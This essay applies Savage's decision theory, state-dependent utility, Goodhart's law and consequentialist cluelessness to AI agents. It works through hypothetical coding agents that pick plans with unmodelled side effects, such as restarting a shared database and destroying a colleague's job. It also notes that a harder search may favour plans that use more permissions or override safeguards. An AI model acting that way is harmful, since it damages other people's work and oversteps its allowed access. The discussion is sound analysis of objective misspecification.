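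The small world's probability nevertheless gives more weight to those values of x where h is large. Its density is

q(x) = ∫ h(x, y) dy / ∬ h(x, y) dx dy,

and Q agrees with area only if q(x) is 1 everywhere, which Savage says is not at all typical. If h(x, y) = x + y, for instance, then q(x) = x + ½, and the right half of the square has a probability of 0.625 under Q although it covers exactly half the area. The trouble does not depend on y, the part of the state that the small world leaves out. The same thing happens if h depends on x alone, because what causes it is that the small world treats h as one consequence with one value.

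In other cases the condition plausibly holds. Savage's example is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the prizes, so a car or a thousand dollars is worth the same to him whichever ticket comes up. An exception would be someone connected to another ticket-holder. If his business partner would win a fortune on ticket 7, a thousand dollars may well mean less to him when that ticket comes up.

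One can also arrange a bet so that the condition is more likely to hold. Earlier in the book, Savage wants to find out which of two eggs a man thinks is more likely to be good, so he offers the man a dollar if the egg he picks is good. He also promises to exchange both eggs for guaranteed good ones either way. Savage doesn't explain the promise, but it plausibly keeps the state of the eggs from affecting how much the man needs the dollar, since he might otherwise need it to buy breakfast if both eggs were rotten.

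### Two ways to repair a checkout page

In the shop example, a finished job is worth 1.6 on average if x is below one half and 0.4 otherwise, for an overall average of 1.0. An unfinished job is worth nothing. The agent can choose between two acts. Act 1 fixes a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, so it finishes the job on busy days and achieves nothing on quiet ones. Act 2 is a partial fix that always provides 70% of the value of a finished job.

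The agent's task model has accurate probabilities, with 0.5 for a busy day, and the correct average value of 1.0 for a finished job. The table compares the true expected values with the results of two calculations that use this average.

| Calculation | Act 1 | Act 2 | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected value | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 | Act 1 |
| Accurate probability P, average value | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 | Act 2 |
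| Small-world probability Q, average value | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 | Act 1 |

The agent chooses act 2 and loses 0.1 compared with the best choice. Savage's formula gives busy days a small-world probability of 1.6 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.8. If the agent used 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would rank the acts correctly, even though busy days are no more common than quiet ones.

If an act finishes the job exactly when an event B occurs, the agent misjudges the act's value by P(B) · [E(h | B) − E(h)], where h is the value of a finished job. For act 1, this error is 0.5 × (1.6 − 1.0) = 0.3. The agent makes no error about act 2, because it delivers the same fraction of the value on every kind of day. Variation in the value of a finished job therefore causes no error if the agent's chance of success does not vary with that value.

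But the two often vary together, and the agent may overestimate an act as easily as underestimate it. A third repair might work only on quiet days, perhaps because it slows the site too much when there are many customers. The agent would value this repair at 0.5, but it is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the partial cure delivered 40% of the value instead of 70%, the agent would choose the quiet-day repair even though the partial cure is worth twice as much.

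One solution is to let the utility of a finished job depend on the state. If the goal assigns 1.6 to a repair on a busy day and 0.4 to one on a quiet day, accurate probabilities give 0.8 for act 1 and 0.7 for act 2. Whoever writes this utility has to know that the value of a repair depends on traffic, and by how much. Suppose she realises that busy days matter more but guesses 1.2 and 0.8. Act 1 then comes to 0.6 and the agent still chooses act 2. If she keeps the average at 1.0, her figure for a busy day has to be above 1.4 before the agent chooses correctly. (All of this assumes that the two repairs have the same side effects. If they don't, "repaired" stands for two different grand-world acts.)

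Giving the agent Q instead has two drawbacks. By an ordinary measure of predictive accuracy, an estimate of 0.8 for busy days is an error, so further training on traffic data would move the estimate back towards 0.5. Q also ranks acts correctly only when the value of their prizes varies in the same proportions as the repair's. If the hosting discount is also a possible outcome, P4 fails and no single probability ranks every act correctly. A utility that varies with the state can represent the values of both outcomes.

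### Mr. Smith's bets

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987), the game theorist Aumann gave Savage a case in which value depends on the state. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops the case. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He may be a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. To find out, a decision theorist lets him bet money on the outcome. But his life would be very different without her, so money may not be worth the same to him in both cases.

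Baccelli assumes that a sum x has a utility of x to Mr. Smith if his wife lives, and considers several ways her death might change this. In one, he would be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much, so x would have a utility of x/2. He believes she has an even chance of surviving. His bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but by Savage's formula they imply that he gives her survival a probability of 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) = 2/3. If her death would leave him so devastated that money had no value to him, his bets would still satisfy every postulate, but they would imply that he was certain she would survive.

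Other reactions do violate the postulates. Suppose widowhood would make Mr. Smith cautious, so that a sum x would have a utility of √x instead of x. He can bet on her death, which he thinks has a probability of one half, or on an event that has a probability of one in ten and can occur only if she lives. For a prize of 100, the bet on the one-in-ten event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of 9, the same bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he switches. This violates P4, so the decision theorist can see that something is wrong. If he became an ascetic who preferred less money to more, his bets would violate P3. His bets therefore violate Savage's postulates when widowhood changes how prizes compare with each other, but not when it makes every difference between prizes larger or smaller in the same proportion.

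Baccelli explains why further bets wouldn't help in the undetected cases. If we multiply the probability of each state by some positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the ranking of acts stays the same. In the shop example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 with values of 1.6 and 0.4 lead to the same choices as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with a value of 1.0 in both states. Savage's theorem singles out one probability distribution only because it also assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this kind of assumption substantially reduces generality.

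The bets that Richens and colleagues use to recover an agent's world model have the same limitation in principle. Their theorem concerns agents that aim only to reach a goal, so success counts equally in every state. If an agent cared more about success in some states than in others, its choices could reveal Q instead of P.

Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, propose to get around the problem by looking at how a person's preferences change when she learns something new about which states are likely. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. For instance, Mr. Smith might have to say what he would prefer if his wife's chances were different from what he believes they are.

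The bathing suit example in Savage's book already contains an answer to Aumann. Having a hundred dollars as a widower and having a hundred dollars with a living wife are different consequences, and once Mr. Smith distinguishes them, the value of each need not depend on the state. In his reply to Aumann's letter, Savage accepted that the difficulty was serious but was willing to live with it until something better came along.

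Finer descriptions also create a difficulty, because Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that brings about that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018) point this out in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. There would have to be an act that gives Mr. Smith a hundred dollars and a living wife even in the states where the operation kills her. In Gaifman and Liu's example of a traveller whose flight may be cancelled, "arrived by plane" would have to be a possible result even in the state where the plane never left. They prove that for acts with finitely many consequences, the theory needs only two constant acts, provided that the person is not indifferent between them.

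### Why a learned agent lacks the guarantee

Savage's person chooses correctly even in a pseudo-microcosm, because her ranking comes from the grand world and Q is whatever probability fits that ranking. The downhearted Mr. Smith places the bets that are best for him. The only mistake would be to take the implied 2/3 for his real opinion.

A learned agent may work in the opposite direction, computing its ranking from probabilities and utilities it already has. The probabilities may come from a predictor learned from data, and the utilities from a goal that someone wrote separately. Savage doesn't discuss such agents, but his definitions imply that they lack his person's guarantee. The shop's agent chooses the wrong act even though it has the correct average value for a repair. A better predictor wouldn't help, because the agent's probability of a busy day is already exactly right. A predictor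 that overestimated that probability at 0.8 would, by luck, have led to the better choice.

The guarantee could partly return if the agent learned its ranking from people who compared whole plans. A shop owner choosing between the two repairs would probably consider that busy days bring in most of the money, even if she never put a number on it. An agent could learn the right ranking from many such choices without anyone writing a utility that varied with traffic. It would also learn her mistakes, including any caused by effects she didn't know about. A reward based on automatic tests contains even less information. If passing the tests earns 1 on busy and quiet days alike, the agent cannot learn from that reward that a repair matters more on busy days.

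Savage thought the possibility of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm that is not a real microcosm was "remote", though he offered no argument for this. He also admitted that his failure to find a usable criterion was at least "ground for caution". His optimism is reasonable for lotteries and carefully designed bets, but much less so for an agent with a separately written goal, because the value of finishing a task often depends on the circumstances in which the agent finishes it.

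Savage complains that nobody can verify the criterion without taking the grand world much too seriously. Calculating E(h − g | B) for the shop would require the full value of a working checkout page in every detailed state that counts as a busy day, which the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. He finds some consolation in consequences whose value is the same in every grand-world state. Any two of these meet the criterion automatically, so a pseudo-microcosm that contains two with different values must be a microcosm. Adding the hosting discount exposes the problem in the shop example for the same reason. "Not repaired" is always worth 0 and the discount is always worth 0.3, so together they give the true probability of a busy day, and the bets on a repair imply a different one.

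But the idea of a consequence with constant value itself depends on the grand world, as Savage reluctantly conceded after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla. The hosting discount, for example, may be worth more after a run of quiet days, when the shop is short of cash. A more modest test is to ask the shop's owner what a repair is worth on a busy day and on a quiet one. Her answer would be enough to correct the agent's choice between the two repairs, but the value might also depend on something she was not asked about, such as whether the warehouse has any stock left.

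## Whether there is a wider-world answer for a local choice to match

Asking whether a locally optimal act stays optimal in the wider world assumes that there is a ranking of acts that accounts for all their effects. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a ranking exists and whether expected utility is the right way to calculate it. Asking the shop's owner what a repair is worth on a busy day assumes much less, only that she has an answer or would have one after some thought.

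### Grouping outcomes without changing the answer

Expected utility makes it possible to match a wider-world standard without spelling it out. If we sort an act's detailed outcomes into groups and value each group at the average of its members, weighted by each member's probability within the group, the act's expected utility stays the same. Philosophers call this partition invariance.

The table applies it to the coding agent's database restart, which has a 0.4 chance of destroying a colleague's job and a loss of 0.5 if that happens. The table assumes that a running job does not affect whether the tests pass.

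| Group | Detailed outcomes (probability, value) | Probability of group | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | no job lost (0.57, 1); job lost (0.38, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Tests fail | no job lost (0.03, 0); job lost (0.02, −0.5) | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The four detailed outcomes give 0.57 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.75. The two groups give 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.75. They have to agree, because the probability of a group C multiplied by the probability of an outcome o within it is just the probability of o:

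Σ P(C) · E(u | C) = Σ P(o) · u(o).

We could also split "job lost" by whether the colleague had a backup, and the total would stay the same as long as 0.5 was the right average. Thoma and Weisberg explain in *Risk writ large* (2017) that this is how expected utility handles Savage's point that every consequence is really a gamble.

The property guarantees only that correct coarse values exist. The 0.8 in the table is the value of passing the tests with a restart. If the agent sets up a private copy instead, no job is at risk and passing is worth 1. An agent that uses one value for "tests pass", however it passed them, will misjudge at least one of the acts. The shop's agent made a similar mistake when it valued every repair at 1.0.

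### Which states to use

The philosopher James Joyce holds that a choice in a small world should be judged by the choice the same person would make in the grand world. He therefore wants a decision theory whose recommendations stay the same however finely someone divides up the world. Savage's formula meets this requirement only if the person chooses the states carefully. Stern (2016) shows this in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* with the example of Iverson, an athlete who dislikes practice.

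Iverson takes "I play well" and "I play badly" as his two states. Suppose playing well is worth 10 to him, playing badly 0, and practising −1. Skipping practice then gives him 10 instead of 9 if he plays well, and 0 instead of −1 if he plays badly. He can't conclude from this that skipping is better whatever the probabilities of the states, because practice affects how likely he is to play well. If it raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.7, practising is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and skipping it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

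One remedy is to use states that the act cannot influence. David Lewis did this in his version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A, K),

where V(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true, and each K is a complete hypothesis about how everything the person cares about depends on what she does. Joyce objects that nobody can entertain hypotheses as detailed as that, so the theory does not apply to the small problems people actually face. His own solution is a formula that works for any division of the world.

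Stern accepts Joyce's objection but keeps Lewis's formula. He replaces each complete hypothesis with a causal graph and the chances that go with it. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The graph can be small, but it must include any common cause of two of its variables.

Stern illustrates this with a hypothesis from the statistician R. A. Fisher that a gene makes people more likely to smoke and to get lung cancer, while smoking does no harm. Stern treats a decision to smoke as an intervention from outside the graph, so the decision cannot change the gene. Someone who believed the hypothesis and enjoyed smoking should therefore smoke. If the graph left out the gene, only an arrow between smoking and cancer could account for the correlation, and she might give up a harmless pleasure.

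A coding agent that learns from server logs could go wrong in the same way. Engineers may often restart a database when the machine is overloaded, and overload may also crash jobs. If the agent's model omits load, restarts will seem to crash jobs even when they don't. The size of a small world therefore matters less than whether it contains the right variables. Joyce and Stern disagree about the formula, but both treat this kind of error as a failure to match an answer that exists.

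### A million dollars as a gamble

Not every theory of rational choice is partition invariant. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a person to care about the spread of an act's outcomes as well as their average. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a risk-averse person has r(p) = p², which gives the average utility of the worse result when the gamble is played twice.

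Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a probability of one third. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we group the outcomes 0 and 1, the group is an even gamble with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. With that value as the group's utility, the value of the whole gamble falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Ordinary expected utility is 1 with or without the grouping.

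The change matters for the theory's best-known application, a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer gamble A to gamble B, and many of them also prefer C to D, a combination that expected utility theory rules out. The table uses Buchak's utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a million dollars and 2 for five million, with r(p) = p².

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, prizes as final outcomes | Risk-weighted, life still uncertain |
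|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

If the prizes are final outcomes, the risk-weighted values fit the common preferences. But a millionaire can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so in the last column Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility with a standard deviation of 0.2. Gamble B is now better than A, as it is under expected utility, because A's appeal was that its outcome was certain, which is no longer true in the grand world.

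A standard deviation of 0.2 favors Buchak's theory. It assumes someone is more than 99.9999% sure that her life without the million will turn out worse than she would normally expect life with it to be. Thoma and Weisberg tried r(p) = pˣ for values of x from 1 to 10 and found none that restored the common preferences. When they cut the standard deviation to 0.1, values of x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 worked, but that requires even more extreme confidence about how life will go, as well as a lot of risk aversion. Someone with x = 2 already turns down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100, if each dollar is worth the same to her.

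Thoma and Weisberg also let the spread shrink as the prize grows, because money protects people against some misfortunes. This helped only for particular combinations of values. They concede that other risk functions, or a more realistic picture of how lives vary, might do better, so their result challenges Buchak's theory but does not refute it.

Buchak agrees that her theory applies only to final outcomes, those whose value to the person depends on nothing further. Someone could instead defend the small-world version by letting the person decide what counts as final. Thoma and Weisberg find this view in Edward McClennen, who argued that a person weighing risks has to stop somewhere, and that further details of the outcomes she stops at don't affect the evaluation. They object that the same person will care about those details on other occasions, for example when she asks what interest the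 million will earn. What she values would then depend on how someone happened to frame the choice.

They add that a person with limited time who accepts Buchak's theory may still do better to use ordinary expected utility in small worlds. Buchak notes that, on some plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend much the same choices in the grand world. Small-world expected utility therefore comes close to her theory's grand-world recommendations, while the small-world version of her theory can be far from them.

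### Shafer's argument by analogy

All of this assumes that the person has grand-world values for the small world to average. The statistician Glenn Shafer rejects that assumption. When presented with evidence that people violate Savage's postulates, his defenders usually reply that the postulates describe how people should choose, not how they do. Shafer answers in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that Savage's case for the postulates itself depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

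According to Shafer, people construct their probabilities and preferences, and also the small worlds in which they make these judgments. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better.

If the shop's owner has years of sales records, choosing a repair is fairly similar to betting at known odds for known prizes. If the shop opened last week, the comparison is weak. Suppose she analyses the choice by traffic and finds that the heavy-traffic repair is worth 0.8 and the partial fix 0.7, but when she analyses it by whether customers are regulars or strangers, the heavy-traffic repair is worth only 0.6. If she has a complete set of grand-world values, at least one analysis has the averages wrong. On Shafer's view, she may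 have no such values, in which case she has two arguments and needs to judge which is more convincing.

Thoma and Weisberg's complaint about framing applies here to some extent. If the owner ignores traffic when she chooses a repair but plans her staffing around it, her decisions will fit together badly. Shafer can reply that this makes the first analysis a poor argument, since he doesn't claim that every analogy is equally good. But calling it poor for that reason means judging a small world by something outside it. So on his view we can still criticise a narrow analysis by using a broader one, even if no analysis is final.

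His view counts heavily against the idea of a complete and exact ranking. People rarely have settled whether losing three hours of computing is worse than a 5% lower chance of passing some tests. His view counts much less against easy comparisons. If two acts are equally likely to pass the tests and only one of them destroys a colleague's work, almost any sensible way of constructing values will rank the other act higher.

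### What Savage conceded

Binmore thinks the theory itself, not just people's ability to use it, is limited to small worlds. He compares it to Euclid's geometry, which works well for a triangle in a field but fails for one that covers much of the Earth's surface. In his reading, Savage saw the danger and restricted his theory accordingly, but later economists ignored the restriction. *Making decisions in large worlds* likewise says Savage firmly believed that the theory is valid only in a small world.

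Savage's words support only part of this. He calls a complete life plan "utterly ridiculous" because it is beyond human powers, and explicitly not because the person might later regret her choice. He makes the same complaint about chess, where the postulates face no special difficulty but there are too many positions. When he later constructs a small world from the grand world, he supposes that all seven postulates hold in the latter. So he concedes that nobody can apply his theory to the grand world, but not that the theory is false there.

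Binmore has a better argument that doesn't depend on the quotation. The postulates require only consistency, and consistency is not always worth having. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own field. Consistency is valuable to Savage's person because she reaches it by revising her gut feelings until they fit together. Savage changed his own answers to the two choices when Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

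A decision-maker's finished probabilities contain everything she has learned from comparing her opinions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, only saves her from having to remember them all. Someone who applies the same rule to an arbitrary set of probabilities will be just as consistent, but she won't have made the comparisons that make consistency worthwhile. Nobody can make all of those comparisons in a large world, so Binmore concludes that consistency with Savage's postulates is no longer the obvious test of a rational choice there.

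This is a good reason to distrust anyone's grand-world probabilities, including an agent's, but it doesn't show that no act is better than another. Every chess position has at least one best move, although in most positions nobody can prove which it is. Science is harder, because no one can list the theories that future evidence will suggest. Binmore's example is Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. In science, "best by her own complete probabilities" may have no definite meaning, and she also needs a way to revise a model that has grown. The case of the colleague's running job is much more like chess, because people already know what a running job is and one command would show whether there is one.

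### Impossible acts

Savage's theory also makes demands that more time and computing power would not help anyone meet. Its proof needs a constant act for every consequence. As Gaifman and Liu point out, the cook therefore has to consider an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. He then has to rank that act against ones he could actually perform. Savage's person must also have preferences about an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, an example from the forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*.

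Gaifman and Liu's version uses only two constant acts, so a traveller never has to imagine a miracle such as arriving on a cancelled flight. Suppose the consequences of those two acts have utilities of 0 and 1, and her flight has a 0.8 chance of running. To find her utility for arriving by plane, she compares an act with a bet. The act gets her there by plane if the flight runs and otherwise gives her the consequence worth 0. The bet gives her the consequence worth 1 in only some of the states where the flight runs, and the consequence worth 0 in all others. If she is indifferent when the winning states have a total probability of 0.6, arriving by plane has a utility of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

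In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu argue that allowing only finitely many consequences excludes some infinite cases, but none that a theory of human decisions needs.

The probabilities we infer from someone's preferences depend on which acts we treat as constant. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 in another. If someone's bets imply that the two states are equally likely when we treat a dollar as having constant value, the same bets imply a probability of 0.6 for the first state when we treat a yen as constant. *State-Dependent Utilities* argues that Savage's small-world problem arises in the same way, because two equivalent descriptions of the same preferences treat different acts as constant. So for a local choice to carry over to the wider world, only the ranking of acts has to match.

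Gaifman and Liu also reverse Savage's procedure of cutting a small world out of a grand one. They start with finitely many states and split them repeatedly. If some numerical probability fits the person's judgments about which events are more likely, this splitting can preserve all of those judgments and produce an infinite model with the fine divisions that Savage's sixth postulate requires.

This makes the grand world less mysterious, but it doesn't show which grand world is right. Suppose the cook has decided only that the egg is more likely to be good than rotten. One larger model gives "rotten" a probability of one in twenty, and another gives it one in five. Both fit his judgment, but with the utilities used earlier for the omelet, breaking the egg into the bowl is best in the first model and using the saucer is best in the second. Choosing between the models requires information about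 eggs.

### Agents that act for other people

McClennen's idea of stopping wherever one chooses is most plausible for a person planning her own life, since she bears many of the consequences of what she leaves out. When a coding agent leaves something out, other people bear the consequences, so the wider-world standard has to come from their preferences, even if the agent has none about the colleague's job.

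If Joyce is right, the agent's designers have to supply correct averages, such as 0.8 instead of 1 for passing the tests through a restart. They can check a value by splitting one outcome into finer ones and seeing whether the total changes. Thoma and Weisberg's result implies that if designers make the agent risk-averse about coarse task outcomes, its caution will depend on how they happened to group those outcomes. Listing the harms and giving each one its proper value is safer.

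Shafer's view suggests that a figure such as 0.5 for a lost job is partly a product of the question used to elicit it, so designers have reason to be wary of treating such figures as measurements. A plain rule, such as asking before restarting anything shared, may be easier to defend. Binmore's argument supports limiting expected-utility planning to settings where the agent can list what might happen. These may include a sealed copy of the database, but probably not a machine with unknown users.

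On any of these views, the restart can be judged without describing the whole grand world. If the restart has a 0.4 chance of destroying the job, it is worth 0.95 − 0.4w, where w is the weight of the loss. The private copy is worth 0.90, so it is better whenever w is more than 0.125. If the colleague puts w at 0.5 and the programmer puts it at 0.2, the copy is better by both figures. If the programmer instead puts it at 0.1, the restart is better by his figure and worse by the colleague's, and someone has to decide whose figure the agent should use.

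## Side effects: when acts with the same task outcome differ in the wider world

The coding agent's task model records the same outcome, "tests pass", whether the agent restarts the shared database or sets up a private copy. In Savage's construction, a small-world consequence is one particular grand-world act, so its value may depend on the state of the world but not on how the person brought it about. The construction therefore doesn't allow "tests pass" to stand for two different grand-world acts, as it does here.

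### A failure that no probability can correct

This problem arises before we can ask whether Savage's condition on probabilities holds. The condition requires E(h − g | B) to equal E(h − g) for every small-world event B. If the consequence h stands for two grand-world acts, neither side of the equation has a definite value.

Adjusting the probabilities doesn't work here, although it corrected the shop agent's choice of repair. Suppose the restart fixes every fault that the private copy fixes, and a few more. The restart then does at least as well on the task as the copy in every state, so it ranks at least as high whatever probabilities the agent uses. Letting the value of success vary from state to state doesn't help either, as long as passing the tests is always better than failing them. And if both acts pass the tests in every state, Savage's definitions make them the same act, so the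 agent cannot prefer one to the other within the small world.

The obvious repair is to split the outcome into "tests pass, service intact" and "tests pass, service broken", but this requires splitting the states too. As *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* explains, citing Joyce, a person who doesn't know which consequence an act has in a given state has divided up the decision problem incorrectly. If the states describe only what is wrong with the database, the agent can't tell which of the two outcomes a restart will produce. The states must also record whether anyone else depends on the service.

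### How much a local choice can lose

Suppose success is worth 10 and failure is worth nothing. Act a succeeds with probability 0.9 and act b with probability 0.8, so their expected values in the task model are 9 and 8, and the agent chooses act a. In the wider world, act a also has a 0.05 chance of breaking a shared service, a loss of 40, while act b has no such risk. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which lowers the value of act a to 7 and makes act b the better choice.

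*Defeasible Decisions* recommends enlarging a small world over time. An agent that does so may commit to one act when more thought would have favoured another, and the two acts together might guarantee a loss. The paper considers this harmless because nobody who has committed to the first act would go on to take the second. That is a fair answer to a worry about inconsistent bets, but it is less reassuring if the first act breaks a service, because further thought then comes too late to prevent the damage.

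Suppose the agent searches harder and finds a third act, c, which succeeds 99% of the time but has a 20% chance of breaking the service.

| Act | Chance of success | Chance of breaking the service | Task value | Omitted loss | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.05 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| c | 0.99 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 8 | 1.9 |

The agent chooses c, the worst of the three.

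How bad can this get? Write U(x) for the task value of an act x and V(x) for its true value, by whatever wider standard applies. The omitted loss L(x) is the difference between them, so V(x) = U(x) − L(x). An omitted benefit counts as a negative loss. L covers omitted and unvalued effects alike. Let m be the act with the highest task value and t the act with the highest true value. By choosing m, the agent falls short of the best it could have done by

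V(t) − V(m) = [U(t) − U(m)] + [L(m) − L(t)].

No act has a higher task value than m, so the first bracket cannot be positive and the shortfall is at most L(m) − L(t). This difference is at most the spread of L (the largest omitted loss among the available acts minus the smallest). With only a and b, the spread is 2 and the shortfall is 1, because a's lead of 1 in task value offsets half of the extra loss. With c added, the spread is 8 and the shortfall is 8 − 1.9 = 6.1.

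Only differences in the loss between acts matter. If every act uses 3 worth of computing, all the true values fall by 3 and their order stays the same. An agent can therefore ignore a very large loss and still choose correctly, provided the loss is common to all the available acts, which usually include declining the task. If every way of passing the tests did 12 worth of damage, the agent could compare a, b and c perfectly and still do harm by choosing any of them.

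The bound is tightest when several acts are almost equal in task value, because the agent's preferred act then has almost no advantage in task value to offset its extra loss. Such near-ties may become more common as agents improve. If five plans each pass the tests at least 98% of the time, their side effects probably determine which is best, but the agent will choose among them based on differences in pass rate of a fraction of a percentage point.

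### What a wider search does

Adding acts to a list can't reduce the spread of their losses and may increase it, as c did. The agent takes the act with the highest task value, so if plans that use more permissions or override more safeguards tend to succeed more often, a harder search will favour them. Task value can't exceed 10 in this example. Moving from a to c raises it from 9 to 9.9, while the omitted loss rises by 6.

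Suppose the agent's search had found act d instead of c, and d succeeds 95% of the time with no risk to the service. Act d is worth 9.5 by either standard, so the agent would choose it and the shortfall would drop from 1 to 0. The spread would still be 2, since a would still be available. If the search had found both c and d, the agent would choose c and fall short by 7.6.

Whether more search helps depends on why the top-scoring acts score highly. By the definition of L, U = V + L, so an act's task value U can be high because its true value V is high or because its omitted loss L is large. All of d's task value of 9.5 is true value, but 8 of c's 9.9 is omitted loss.

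Mathematicians have studied this pattern as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, or how often extreme discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the measure becomes less informative about the goal but increasing it still maximises the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), results for the distributions studied so far suggest that optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, but becomes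 useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

This makes a coding agent's permissions important. If the agent works on a sealed copy where its actions can't cause anyone more than 2 units of harm or bring an unexpected benefit, the shortfall can't exceed 2 units, however long it searches. With administrator access to shared machines, a few of the plans available to it may be catastrophic, and a longer search is more likely to find one.

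### Whether remote effects cancel

So far, the omitted loss has covered only effects on one shared service. Strictly, it includes every difference an act makes, however far in the future. A restart may keep a colleague late at work, so she catches a later train and meets different people. If these effects vary enormously from act to act, the bound is useless, and people have no better grounds for planning locally than agents do.

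Moral philosophers have debated this mainly as a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. The usual defence of ignoring remote effects goes like this:

1. Which of two acts is better depends on all of their consequences.
2. We can foresee only some of those consequences.
3. The consequences we can't foresee make no difference to the comparison.
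4. So we should choose the act whose foreseeable consequences are better.

Premise 3 needs the most support. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act eventually shrink to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", which are unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in its immediate effects. J. J. C. Smart later compared remote consequences to the last ripples on a pond. Greaves, who quotes both philosophers in *Cluelessness*, finds the idea implausible. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays her, himself and the people they go on to meet by a few seconds. If any of those people conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. Anything this child does that the other would not have done is also an effect of helping the old lady, and these effects grow in number with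 each generation.

Greaves uses a random walk to argue that an act's good and bad remote effects are unlikely to cancel closely enough to be ignored. The walk starts at zero, and each coin toss adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. The expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 8 after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. Remote effects will almost certainly cancel in part, but the expected remainder likewise grows with their number. To be ignored, it would have to stay smaller than the value of helping one person across one road. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

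James Lenman used this to attack consequentialism in 2000. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that acts that affect who will exist normally have massive and inscrutable effects. Many of the most morally important acts are of this kind, and a great many trivial acts help to cause acts of this kind. He concludes that we can foresee only a tiny part of what matters.

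Greaves defends premise 3 by restating it as a claim about expected value. Helping the old lady could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that the dictator would come to power because nobody helped her. If the two possibilities are equally probable, together they contribute zero to the difference in expected value. In the notation above, the remote effects add the same expected loss to every act, so they do not change which act is best.

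Lenman had objected that this depends on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle contradicts itself if we apply it without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about its colour. Red has a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours including red.

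Greaves answers that the contradiction rules out only the unrestricted principle. Everyone reasons from indifference about a coin they have never seen tossed, and on her view we couldn't interpret medical trials without doing something similar. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but thinks the principle is clearly safe to apply to pairs of mirror-image stories. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we can't defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean abandoning practical rationality altogether, not just consequentialism. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, holds that consequences about which we have no idea give us no reason for or against an act, so the reasons we can see decide the matter.

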